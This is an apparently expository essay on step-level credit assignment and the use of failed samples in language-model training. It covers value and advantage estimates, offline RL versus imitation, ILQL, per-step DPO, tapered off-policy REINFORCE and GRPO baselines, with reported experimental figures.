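Filtering and weighting both give a whole sample one number, so they treat every step in it the same way. A filter therefore discards the correct steps in failed samples and keeps the mistakes in successful ones. This problem is worse for long samples. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first mistake in failed attempts at hard maths problems, and more than 60% of these mistakes came after the fiftieth step. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn, followed by dozens of correct moves that receive the same penalty as the wrong call.

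Researchers call the problem of working out what each step contributed credit assignment.

### The value and advantage of a step

The value of a point in a sample is the reward the policy can expect if it finishes from there. To estimate it, a developer cuts the sample at that point, has the model write several completions and averages their rewards. For a prompt $x$, the steps so far $y_{<i}$ and a next step $y_i$, the standard definitions are

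$$Q(y_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[r \mid x, y_{<i}, y_i\right], \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_{y_i\sim\pi}\left[Q(y_i)\right], \qquad A(y_i) = Q(y_i) - V$$

$Q$ is the value after taking the step, $V$ the value before it, and $A$ the advantage of the step.

Suppose that at some point in a solution the model takes a sound step half the time and a faulty one otherwise. 9 of 10 completions succeed after the sound step, and 2 of 10 succeed after the faulty one. The value before the step is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2=0.55$, so the sound step has an advantage of $+0.35$ and the faulty one $-0.35$.

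Filtering the same samples leaves some faulty steps in the training data. Of 20 samples, 11 succeed, and 2 of those contain the faulty step. A model that copied these proportions would take the faulty step 18% of the time. If its completions on new problems succeeded at the same rates as before, it would be right 77% of the time, compared with 90% if it always took the sound step. More rounds of filtering with fresh samples would close the gap, since each round multiplies the ratio of sound to faulty steps by 4.5. Computing advantages identifies the better step without these extra rounds, using the original samples and their completions.

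A step can be correct without having a high advantage. Setlur, Garg and colleagues illustrate this in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) with a problem in which 4 apples and 3 pears cost \$25, while 7 apples and 6 pears cost \$49. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives the price of an apple, \$1. Adding the two equations gives $11x+9y=74$, which is true but unhelpful, and the model's completions from there are only sometimes right. A stronger model might reach the right answer from there every time, so the value of a step depends on the model that finishes the solution.

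An invalid step can also have a high value. Striking out the sixes in $\frac{16}{64}$ gives the correct answer, $\frac{1}{4}$, so the step has a value of 1, and neither step values nor a final-answer check can detect the error on this problem.

### When offline RL beats imitation

Full offline RL learns the values of steps from a fixed pool of samples, then favours the steps with high values. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared this with imitation on tasks where the total reward is at most 1, such as those where a final check returns 0 or 1.

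Their upper bound on how far imitation can fall short of the best policy has two parts. The first is the length of the task multiplied by the mismatch between the data and the best policy, and more data of the same quality doesn't reduce it. The second also grows with task length but shrinks in proportion to the number of samples. The upper bound for offline RL goes to zero as the data grows, as long as the data includes what the best policy would do. However, its main part shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

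Kumar and colleagues prove that when demonstrations are perfect, no offline method can beat imitation by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. But if noisy data covers the situations that the best policy visits often, the limit on offline RL's error grows only with the square root of the task's length, while the limit for imitating an expert grows in proportion to length. Making a task 100 times as long would multiply these limits by 10 and 100, respectively. Noisy data can even be more useful than expert data to offline RL, because it contains small mistakes and the actions that recover from them.

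Offline RL also suits tasks with only a few critical decisions. A robot can approach an object along many routes but must grasp it carefully. Imitation tries to reproduce the demonstrator's exact route, while a reward-based method can learn that most routes work. For tasks with about one critical decision per run, Kumar and colleagues prove that one offline RL method can do at least as well as imitation, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes the data covers every action in every situation.

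Value learning can also combine parts of different samples, which RL researchers call stitching. Suppose one agent quickly finds the file that contains a bug but then writes a bad patch. Another wastes 40 turns before it opens the same file, and then writes a good patch. Filtering keeps the whole second run, including the wasted turns. If each turn slightly reduces the reward, value learning can join the quick search to the good patch, because both runs passed through the same situation.

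Stitching is harder within a single piece of text. Once two solutions diverge, their full texts never match again, so a value learned from one helps the other only if the network generalises across similar partial solutions.

Filtering a poor dataset before imitating it can help, but in Kumar and colleagues' analysis the limit still grows in proportion to the length of the task. They made this comparison only in theory. Their robot-arm experiments compared plain imitation with CQL, an offline RL method that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data. All the datasets for a task were the same size, and the figures are success rates.

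| Robot task | Imitation, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

CQL needed careful tuning. Untuned, it scored between 12% and 23% on the expert data, no better overall than imitation. On human demonstrations, tuned CQL did better than imitation at hammering but worse at opening a door. On a large maze, it never reached the goal, while imitation reached it 5% of the time.

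Kumar and colleagues also tested a method between the two, which estimates the values of the policy that produced the data and then improves that policy once. On seven Atari games with noisy data, it did clearly worse than CQL, which improves the policy repeatedly. Their theory covers a finite number of situations, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model, which has to generalise to text outside its training data.

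### Noisy rewards and implicit language Q-learning

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, adapted these ideas to text. Their method, ILQL, trains a network to estimate $Q$ and $V$ at every token. The target for a token's $Q$ is any immediate reward plus the slightly discounted $V$ of the point that follows. The network fits $V$ to the $Q$ values of the tokens in the data by minimising

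$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(Q<V)\right|\,(Q-V)^2\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(Q<V)$ is 1 if $Q$ is below $V$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.5$, this makes $V$ the ordinary average. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to the better tokens. For two equally common steps with values of 0.9 and 0.2, the solution is $V=0.2+0.7\tau$, which is 0.55 at $\tau=0.5$ and 0.83 at $\tau=0.9$. An early step then gets credit for the good continuations that the data contains and not only for the typical one.

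Snell and colleagues compared ILQL with a version that used plain averages on Wordle, a word-guessing game. In an artificial dataset, 9% of the games came from a strong player. Another 45.5% copied that player's first two guesses and then repeated them for the remaining turns, and the rest came from a mediocre player. About five in six games with the strong opening therefore went badly, so the opening's average result was low. ILQL rated the best moves above the others more often than the averaging version did. On games by real players, where each wrong guess loses a point, ILQL averaged −2.13, the averaging version −2.23, filtered fine-tuning −2.38 and plain fine-tuning −2.61.

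ILQL generates text with an ordinary SFT model, but it adds a multiple of each possible token's advantage, $Q-V$, to the token's log-probability, which raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly.

Noisy rewards give value learning another benefit. Snell and colleagues trained models on 4 million Reddit comments, with a reward of 0 for a harmless comment, −5 for a moderately toxic one and −10 for a very toxic one. Then they changed every −5 at random to 0 or −10. Half of the moderately toxic comments now had a perfect score, so a filter that kept the top scores kept them too. The value network trained on similar comments with both labels, and the best fit to an even mix of 0 and −10 is still −5. These were the average rewards of the comments that the trained models wrote:

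| Training | Original rewards | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | −3.51 | −3.48 |
| Top-scoring comments only | −0.74 | −1.61 |
| ILQL | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The averaging version also scored 0.0 in both columns, so averaging over similar samples is enough to explain the robustness in this test, as with the rule Eisenstein and colleagues used against lucky guesses. If the noise comes from the scorer, scoring each sample several times and filtering on the mean is a remedy that takes less compute.

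In a small study with human raters, comments from Snell and colleagues' strongest setting got no toxic ratings out of 164, but they hardly overlapped with real replies. Comments from a milder setting got four toxic ratings and overlapped with real replies as much as those from filtered fine-tuning, which got 12 toxic ratings out of 158.

ILQL also made little difference when the data already suited the reward. In a game where a model asks questions to identify a picture, ILQL averaged −5.21, compared with −5.07 for filtering. When the reward penalised questions that drew a yes or no, most of the data became poor, and ILQL scored −5.57, compared with −7.48 for filtering. The experiments used GPT-2 small, and ILQL took about twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning.

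### Correct synthetic solutions and their limits

Setlur and colleagues applied step-level credit to synthetic maths data. They used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems modelled on GSM8K and MATH, with worked solutions. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2, on about 8,000 to 128,000 of these examples.

The error rate fell slowly as the number of problems $D$ grew, roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. Doubling the data cut errors by 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH. If the trends continued, halving the error rate would take about 100 times as much data on GSM8K and a million times as much on MATH.

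The fine-tuned model's own solutions were better training material than the larger models' solutions. Setlur and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model, kept up to four different ones with the right answer, and trained a fresh copy of DeepSeek-Math on them. This worked about as well as doubling the number of problems and solutions from the larger models. Extra variety explains only part of the gain, since training on one self-written solution per problem still beat training on one from the larger models by more than a percentage point. The self-written solutions were more probable under the original model, and the researchers think it could learn from them while memorising less.

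Next, the researchers kept the set of problems fixed, at 8,000 or 16,000, and added more solutions that the model had written and that reached the correct final answer. Accuracy stopped improving on MATH and fell on GSM8K. Because only the final answer was checked, solutions with spurious steps got through, and each extra batch added more of those steps.

To test this explanation, the researchers looked for steps in each problem after which the model usually failed, and inserted these spurious steps at random into solutions that still ended correctly. One solution, about the weights of a bag and a briefcase, includes the spurious claim that the husband weighs 2 pounds but still reaches the right answer. A model trained on the altered set did worse than the model that had written the solutions. Every sample had a reward of 1, so filtering by final answer would not have removed any of them.

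### Pairs that isolate a bad step

The wrong solutions contain information about which steps to avoid. Setlur and colleagues used this information through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Simply pairing a right solution with a wrong one did not improve on SFT for MATH, and results got worse as the dataset grew. Training on such a pair favours every step of the right solution, including the spurious ones, and penalises every step of the wrong one, including the sound ones.

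This failure doesn't always occur. Lanchantin and colleagues later used a fixed pool of such pairs to raise a Llama model's maths score by about 6 points.

The version that worked shortens the rejected text so that it ends at a bad step:

1. The fine-tuned model writes eight wrong solutions to a problem.
2. From each step of each one, it writes five completions, and the step counts as recoverable if any of them reaches the right answer.
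3. The first step with the lowest estimated value becomes the end of the rejected text, and everything after it is dropped.
4. DPO trains on this shortened text paired with a correct solution.

Using the best of five completions changes which steps stand out. If a single completion succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of five succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^5$. For the sound and faulty steps in the earlier example, this probability is nearly 1.00 and 0.67 respectively, so the gap between them narrows from 0.70 to 0.33. On a hard problem where the sound step leads to success 10% of the time and the faulty step never does, the gap widens from 0.10 to 0.41. The method therefore focuses on steps that the model can hardly recover from.

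Models trained on these per-step pairs did about as well as models trained with SFT on eight times as many problems. The pairs also raised the accuracy of the model trained on planted spurious steps by more than 6%. They raised the average value at every step of a solution, while ordinary pairs raised it only at the less important steps.

Setlur and colleagues also added pairs that end at weak steps in correct solutions, which lowered the error rate on MATH further at every dataset size. In another variation, they ran SFT only on solutions, right or wrong, that contained no step with a very low advantage. Filtering this way beat filtering by final answer and avoided the decline on GSM8K, though it did worse than per-step pairs. It is the simpler option for a developer who wants to avoid pushing probabilities down, since doing so can make training unstable.

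The eight-fold figure measures savings in problems and teacher-written solutions, not in computing. It also comes from 7-billion-parameter models and maths benchmarks that are easy for current models, so it is weak evidence of how large the gain would be today.

### How the pairs reproduce advantage weights

Setlur and colleagues prove that an idealised form of per-step DPO leads to the same policy as weighting every step by its advantage. In this form, the two texts in a pair share all their steps except the last. Call the alternatives for that last step $a$ and $b$. The pair is labelled so that $a$ wins with probability $\sigma(A(a)-A(b))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. DPO models the same probability as

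$$\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b)}\right)$$

The loss is lowest when the two probabilities agree, which means that

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b)}\; e^{(A(a)-A(b))/\beta}$$

This holds for every pair of alternatives, so the new policy multiplies the old probability of each step by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescales, as reward weighting does for whole samples. In the example, the advantages differ by 0.7, so the sound step wins 67% of the comparisons. With $\beta=0.35$, the trained model would be 7.4 times as likely to take the sound step as the faulty one, choosing it 88% of the time.

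The main experiments only approximate this. Their pairs usually don't share a beginning, and the correct solution is always labeled as preferred, however small the difference in advantage. The theorem gives a reason to expect cutting the rejected text at a bad step to help, but it doesn't predict how much.

### Starting from an over-trained model

The accuracy of a step's estimated advantage depends on the completions used to calculate it. If a model has memorised its training problems, it reaches the right answer even after a useless step, so the step looks harmless.

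Setlur and colleagues demonstrated this with a small path-finding task. A graph has two arms that meet at a centre, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given end. Only the first move is hard, because the model has to choose the correct arm. After that, it can copy the path from the input. With ordinary SFT, GPT-2 memorised the first move for each training graph, which did not help on new graphs. Switching from SFT to per-step DPO after 60 or 200 training steps sharply reduced errors on new graphs, but switching after 580 worked no better than continuing with SFT.

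By then the model already made the memorised move reliably, and its completions on the training graphs succeeded, so the move had a high estimated value and further training reinforced it. Setlur and colleagues' theoretical guarantee has the same weakness, because the guaranteed improvement shrinks by the amount that the advantages are overestimated. A developer can reduce the risk by estimating step values with an early checkpoint, or on problems that were not in the SFT data. For their maths experiments, the researchers generated samples with a model trained for only two passes over the data, while the SFT models they compared against were trained for up to five.

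### What step-level credit costs

Completions add up quickly. With eight wrong solutions per problem, eight steps in each and five completions per step, one problem needs 320 completions, and 16,000 problems need about 5 million. Measuring small advantages takes many more completions per step. To distinguish success rates of 55% and 45% with a 95% margin of error no larger than the 10-point gap, a developer needs about 190 completions from each step.

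If a solution goes wrong at a single decisive step, a developer can find that step by bisection instead of testing every step. The developer samples completions from the middle of the solution to see which half contains the mistake, then repeats the test on that half until one step remains. A 64-step solution needs six tests instead of 64. Bisection can fail when the model makes several mistakes or recovers from some of them.

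Another way to save compute is to train a step-level scorer, usually called a process reward model, once and reuse it. *SSPO* (2025) notes that step-by-step human labels for training it are expensive, and *GRPO-$\lambda$* (2025) notes that generating the training data with tree search, which explores many branches of a solution, takes a lot of compute. According to Yang and colleagues, training the Qwen2.5-Math process reward models required about 3 million completions. Such scorers also tend to do worse on hard problems.

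Many recent methods try to avoid this expense. Zhang counts 56 methods of credit assignment for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026. *Q-SFT* (2025) trains the model's token probabilities to serve as $Q$ values, so it needs no separate value outputs and its training is much like SFT. *SSPO* gets step values from the model itself instead of training a separate scorer.

*InT*, whose authors include two members of the eight-fold study, Setlur and Kumar, replaces values with a comparison. The model reads its own failed attempt beside a reference solution, finds the first mistake and writes one corrected step. This is much easier than solving the problem, and it needs no branching completions to locate the mistake. Yang and colleagues tried it on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times each, then drew 32 completions per problem:

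| Completions start after | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original mistake | 29 | 0.07% |
| A correction written without the reference | 47 | 0.17% |
| A correction written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |

The researchers then ran SFT on the error-free beginning of each attempt plus the corrected step. Without the beginning, the model might make a different mistake before reaching the point where the correction applied. The model trained on both solved 202 of 235 training problems at least once, compared with 162 when the beginning was left out. Adding the rest of the successful solution cut the number to 111. Yang and colleagues suspect that copying full solutions reduces the variety of solutions the model tries.

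After a further stage of online RL, the model scored nearly 14% higher than at the start on a set of only 40 olympiad problems. Some of that gain came from the RL. The method needs reference solutions, which many agent tasks lack.

Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, use partial solutions as starting points for online RL. They take the best solution to a problem, cut it off at a line, usually an early one, and have the model write new endings. Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time from the beginning and 30% of the time from a good partial solution. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 85% from the beginning and 6% from the partial solution. If they all failed, the model would learn nothing from them. The lines kept from the old solution serve only as context, so the model doesn't have to imitate any bad steps among them.

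Zhoubian and colleagues then train a value model on completions from tree search to predict the final reward from a partial solution, without anyone having to label individual lines as right or wrong. This suits programming, where a test suite can only judge a finished program. In their tests on several coding benchmarks, the full method beat ordinary online RL, though searching with the value model requires extra computation with each use.

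Restarting an agent from the middle of a run is difficult because a web page may have changed or a tool may have altered a file. Some methods avoid reruns by judging each step after the run has finished, or by relabelling a failed run as a success at something else it achieved. *TRCA* (2026) warns that such methods may need successful runs for comparison, and these are scarce early in training.

Text logs may also lack the information needed to assign credit. Zhang constructs two situations that produce identical logs, although the same action raises the chance of success by half in one and lowers it by half in the other. The action's effect depends on a condition that the logs don't record, so more logs wouldn't show whether the action helped.

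The safest approach is to save the whole environment at the chosen step and restore it before each completion. Feeding the earlier text back to the model takes fewer resources, but it doesn't restore files or web pages, and it can add noise even to estimates for plain text. A developer can measure that noise by repeating the same branch several times, and should trust only advantages clearly larger than the differences between repeats.

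## Pushing the model away from failed samples

Filtering gives a failed sample a weight of zero, so the sample has no effect on training. A negative weight instead trains the model to make that sample less likely. The difference matters most when successes are scarce. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, filtering keeps one sample and discards 49 examples of what to avoid.

### Where the probability goes

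In the invented maths example, SFT on a wrong solution raises the score for wrong solutions and lowers the score for careful ones by 0.3 units and for faulty ones by 0.2. Giving the wrong solution a weight of −1 reverses these changes, so the scores for careful and faulty solutions rise in proportion to how likely each already is. This can't teach a method that the model would never try. If the most likely alternative to one mistake is another mistake, the score for that other mistake rises the most.

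A negative weight on a whole sample also makes its correct steps less likely, and failed samples often contain many. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 solutions with wrong answers. The model improved a lot and ended only 5% to 10% behind one trained on correct solutions to the same problems. Training on a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem protects some of these correct steps, because the positive and negative updates largely cancel on steps that both solutions contain. Per-step preference pairs protect more of them by ending the rejected text at the bad step. The cancelling may also help explain a result by Hamdan and Yuret, cited in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), that models learn much more from near-misses than from random wrong answers.

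### Why old failures can wreck a model

SFT on a success maximises $\log\pi$, which can't exceed zero. A failure with a weight of −1 adds $-\log\pi$ to the quantity that training maximises, and this term has no upper limit. Suppose the generator wrote a certain failed solution 10% of the time:

| Current probability of the failed solution | Size of the term, $-\log\pi$ | Errors avoided since the row above |
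|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9 in 100 attempts |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.9 in 100 attempts |

Each tenfold fall in a failed sample's probability adds the same 2.3 to the objective, however few errors it prevents. Training can therefore keep raising the objective without limit by making a rare error rarer. A real model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so these changes eventually damage good text too.

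Online RL mostly stops pushing against an error once it becomes rare, because a model that makes one only once in a thousand attempts seldom has a sample of it to train on. With a fixed pool, the model trains on the same failure in every pass. The push on the failure's score also grows slightly as its probability falls, from 0.9 units at a probability of 0.1 to 0.999 at 0.001.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, worked out when such training settles down. Let $k$ be the total weight on failures divided by the total weight on successes. If a method appears in a share $m_+$ of the successes and $m_-$ of the failures, the model settles at using it with probability

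$$\frac{m_+ - k\,m_-}{1-k}$$

as long as $k$ is below 1 and the result lies between 0 and 1. For a method that appears in 60% of successes and 40% of failures, training on successes alone gives 60%. Adding the failures raises this to 67% at $k=0.25$ and 80% at $k=0.5$. At $k=2/3$ the formula reaches 100%, and beyond that the scores grow without end. When $k$ is 1 or more, the model has no stable point to settle at, whatever the shares.

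Huo and colleagues saw the same pattern in small artificial tasks. As they gave failures more weight, reward first rose above the level reached with successes alone, then fell, and finally collapsed. The collapse didn't happen when they stopped pushing the model away from failures it had already moved far from, but it still happened when they stopped pushing it away from nearby failures instead.

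### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the classical algorithm that multiplies each sample's push by its reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* adapts it to old samples by weakening each failure as the model moves away from it. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a generator $q$, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[w(x,y)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\right], \qquad w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a success} \\ \min\left(\dfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)},\,1\right) & \text{for a failure} \end{cases}$$

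The ratio $\pi/q$ is an importance weight, like the one in iw-SFT, but it applies only to failures and can't exceed 1. For the failed solution in the table, the weight falls from 1 to 0.1 and then 0.01. Its contribution to the objective is now proportional to $\pi$, so suppressing the error improves the objective only in proportion to the number of errors prevented. The paper proves that this objective has an upper limit, and that the limit disappears if failures keep any fixed minimum weight.

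Successes keep their full weight, exactly as in filtered SFT, because the ratio would give the least weight to correct solutions that the model finds unlikely, which are the ones it most needs to learn. For failures, capping the ratio at 1 prevents a few large ratios from dominating a batch. The weight of a long failure falls quickly as the model becomes less likely to produce it. If each token of a 200-token failure becomes 1% less likely, the failure's weight falls to 0.13.

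The researchers had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and 32 to each in MATH, then trained it on those solutions in a single pass. On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but the model then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer. Training only on successes was stable but ended up scoring substantially lower than the tapered method. The tapered method also nearly doubled single-attempt accuracy on MATH.

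The balance between successes and failures made a large difference. Subtracting a constant $c$ from every reward gives successes a weight of $1-c$ and failures $-(1+c)$, so a pool with a share $s$ of successes behaves like one with a share

$$\tilde s = \frac{s(1-c)}{s(1-c)+(1-s)(1+c)}$$

On pools of 50,000 samples, accuracy peaked when this effective share was 10% to 20%, whether the real share was 10% or 50%, and dropped markedly when the effective share was above 50%. For a pool that is half right, an effective share of 15% means $c=0.7$, so each failure starts with nearly six times the weight of a success. The taper reduces the weight of failures as the model stops producing them; without it, $k$ would stay far above 1.

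In a related test over several rounds, the researchers kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with incorrect ones. This raised GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for random samples. The selection also gives every solved problem one success, so the gain may come partly from a better mix of problems.

In these reasoning experiments, the model at the start of each round always generated the samples. The method needs the generator's probabilities, and the researchers expect numerical difficulties with pools from other models. Huo and colleagues tested a variant that estimates those probabilities, using a fixed pool of Countdown solutions the model had not written. They trained a half-billion-parameter model and counted a puzzle as solved if any of eight attempts was right. The model solved 14.0% of puzzles after training on successes alone, 14.4% with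 the variant, and 15.7% with their own method, which keeps failures at full weight until they become unlikely and then reduces the weight exponentially. The failures therefore added little here. Huo and colleagues chose each method's settings on the same kind of test that produced these scores.

### The group baseline in GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is one of the most widely used online RL methods for maths and code. The current model writes a group of samples for each prompt, and the advantage of sample $i$ is

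$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{d}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $d$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

In the running example, half of the model's answers are right, so the mean reward is 0.5. Subtracting it gives a right answer an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, scales these to +1 and −1. Correct answers get the same advantage whether the reasoning was careful or lucky, so the baseline doesn't help with spurious steps.

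If 30% of the answers were right, the unscaled advantages would be +0.7 for right answers and −0.3 for wrong ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that successes and failures always have the same total weight, $s(1-s)$ per sample for a success rate of $s$. That total is largest when half of the samples succeed. When all fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

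When samples come fresh from the current model, subtracting a baseline from their rewards makes training less noisy without changing its average direction. Training a model on its own unfiltered output leaves it unchanged on average, so subtracting the same amount from every reward has no average effect. For the same reason, training on successes with a weight of 1, on failures with a weight of −1, or on both with weights of 1/2 and −1/2 has the same average effect.

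None of this holds for a fixed pool once the model has moved away from the generator. The equal totals then make $k$ equal to 1, and Huo and colleagues' analysis predicts endless drift at that value. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a similar loss of balance in online systems whose samples arrive late.

A simple remedy is to lower the baseline, as in AsymRE, a method from Meta. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the advantages to +0.6 for successes and −0.4 for failures. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that this is the same as adding a small amount of imitation of every sample, good or bad. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that another policy's failures are not particularly worth learning from. This seems to contradict the result for the tapered method, which works best with a low share of successes.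 The likely reason for the difference is that AsymRE has no taper, so its failures need a small weight from the start.

### How much the failures contribute

If the average effects are the same, any difference between these methods in online training must come from small groups of samples, repeated updates on one batch or details of the optimiser. When the model happens to write only one right solution, raising the probability of that solution makes the other right solutions less likely. Training against a wrong solution instead makes all the alternatives more likely, including the right ones the model didn't write.

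Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the effects of correct and incorrect samples separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, drawing eight fresh samples per problem and using only the correct ones, only the incorrect ones, or both. The table gives the share of test problems the model solved in at least one of 1, 16 or 256 attempts.

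| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| Right samples only | 74.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 90.6% | 95.5% |
| Both, with right samples at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 92.4% | 96.7% |

The model trained only on failures nearly matched GRPO when given one attempt, and it kept its success rate over many attempts. Training only on successes made the outputs much less varied, and the model did worse than the untrained model when given four or more attempts. The base models were strong and already had good alternatives to their mistakes. Training on failures alone also began to make the model worse after hundreds of steps, but the version that included successes at a low weight did not have this problem.

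Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that ignoring failures did much less harm. They ran RAFT with fresh samples in each iteration, and added RAFT++, which corrects for changes in the model between updates and limits the size of each update. Plain REINFORCE used rewards of +1 and −1 without a baseline. The figures are averages over three maths tests.

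| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Plain REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down as its outputs lost variety.

To find out why GRPO beat plain REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues changed one part at a time. Dropping the prompts where all four samples failed gave the largest gain in training reward. Dropping those where all four succeeded helped little, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from ignoring prompts where every sample failed. On those prompts, plain REINFORCE makes four wrong samples less likely but has no correct one to move towards.

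It is still unclear how much of GRPO's gain comes from dropping prompts whose samples all failed or were all right. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, subtracting each prompt's average reward brought no improvement on its own, even though it also gives the all-failed prompts zero weight. Their Reinforce-Rej, which is plain REINFORCE without the all-failed and all-right prompts, did match GRPO. But in *Learning-Zone Energy* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.5% on three maths tests when trained with Reinforce-Rej and 47.5% with ordinary GRPO.

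### Filtered SFT against online RL in 2026

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares filtered SFT and GRPO on the same 100 problems, with the same budget of 19,200 samples. Each problem applies a series of filters and operations to a range of integers, and the answer is a single integer. For filtered SFT, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote all the samples before training. For GRPO, the model wrote them during training, as it was updated over 300 steps. On problems of mixed difficulty, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 69.6% with filtered SFT and to 78.8% with GRPO, even though Chaudhry tuned only the SFT runs.

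Three rounds of filtered SFT, with new samples drawn each round, closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. On 73 problems that the starting model sometimes solved, one round reached 66.9%, three rounds reached 70.1%, and GRPO reached 77.8%. GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. On a set of 100 test problems with 64 attempts each, the starting model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

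The filtered SFT in this comparison had a fixable weakness. Chaudhry kept every correct sample without capping the number per problem, so only 595 of the 7,961 samples in the mixed set came from hard problems. Most of GRPO's gain on that set was on hard problems. A cap like ReST-EM's might have narrowed the gap. The results cover only one synthetic task and one model, and they don't contradict Xiong and colleagues, whose RAFT drew new samples in every iteration from a collection of about 860,000 problems.

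Cui and colleagues also compared RAFT with GRPO, and the result depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, GRPO averaged 47.5% and RAFT 37.6%. The RAFT average is recalculated from its three test scores, which don't match the printed average. With 1.5 billion parameters, the two methods were about level, with GRPO at 32.6% and RAFT at 33.0%. Each figure is the best score that a model reached at any point in training, so small differences mean little.

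A developer can also use both methods. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model that was trained with GRPO until it stopped improving. Filtered SFT then improved it further by passing on the reasoning of single-domain teacher models. The report argues that GRPO makes poor use of rare right answers, which filtered SFT can reinforce. It also reports that giving failures less weight made the RL stage more stable.

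### Signs of trouble

The training loss can improve while the model gets worse. In DPO, for example, the loss falls as a right solution becomes more likely relative to a wrong one, even if both become less likely. If the right one falls from 10% to 5% and the wrong one from 10% to 0.1%, the ratio between them rises from 1 to 50, but the model now writes the right solution half as often. A developer can detect this by tracking the log-probability of a separate set of good samples. If that log-probability keeps falling, probability is moving to text that nobody has scored.

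Broken output is an easily spotted sign that training is pushing the model too hard away from failures. After DPO on the fixed Countdown pool, only 66% of the model's answers were valid arithmetic expressions, compared with more than 99% for the methods that limited the push. The size of the gradient can give an earlier warning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* reports that the gradient kept growing without a cap on the importance weights, but a standard limit on the gradient's size hid the damage. With a much looser limit and a pool of 60% failures, 31% of the model's outputs were "bad reasonings" by the end, up from 12% before training. Developers should therefore record the gradient's size before applying any limit.

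Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Pushing the model hard away from failed samples can raise entropy by spreading probability over many poor alternatives. But entropy can also fall. *BAPO* (2025) reports that including more unlikely tokens from failed samples in the updates lowered performance and made entropy fall faster. A sharp change in either direction is a reason to stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint and give the failed samples less weight.

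### When to draw fresh samples

Fresh samples are worth generating when the pool no longer contains the mistakes the model makes now. The taper gives a way to measure this. If the average weight $\pi/q$ of the failures is close to zero, the model has stopped writing most of them, and another pass will teach it little. If its new solutions still often fail, the pool probably doesn't cover the remaining mistakes.

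Online RL doesn't always need more samples, since both of Chaudhry's methods used the same number. But the samples have to be generated during training, so the generator and the verifier must be fast enough to keep up. Lanchantin and colleagues made this easier by updating the generator only once every hundred steps, without hurting performance.

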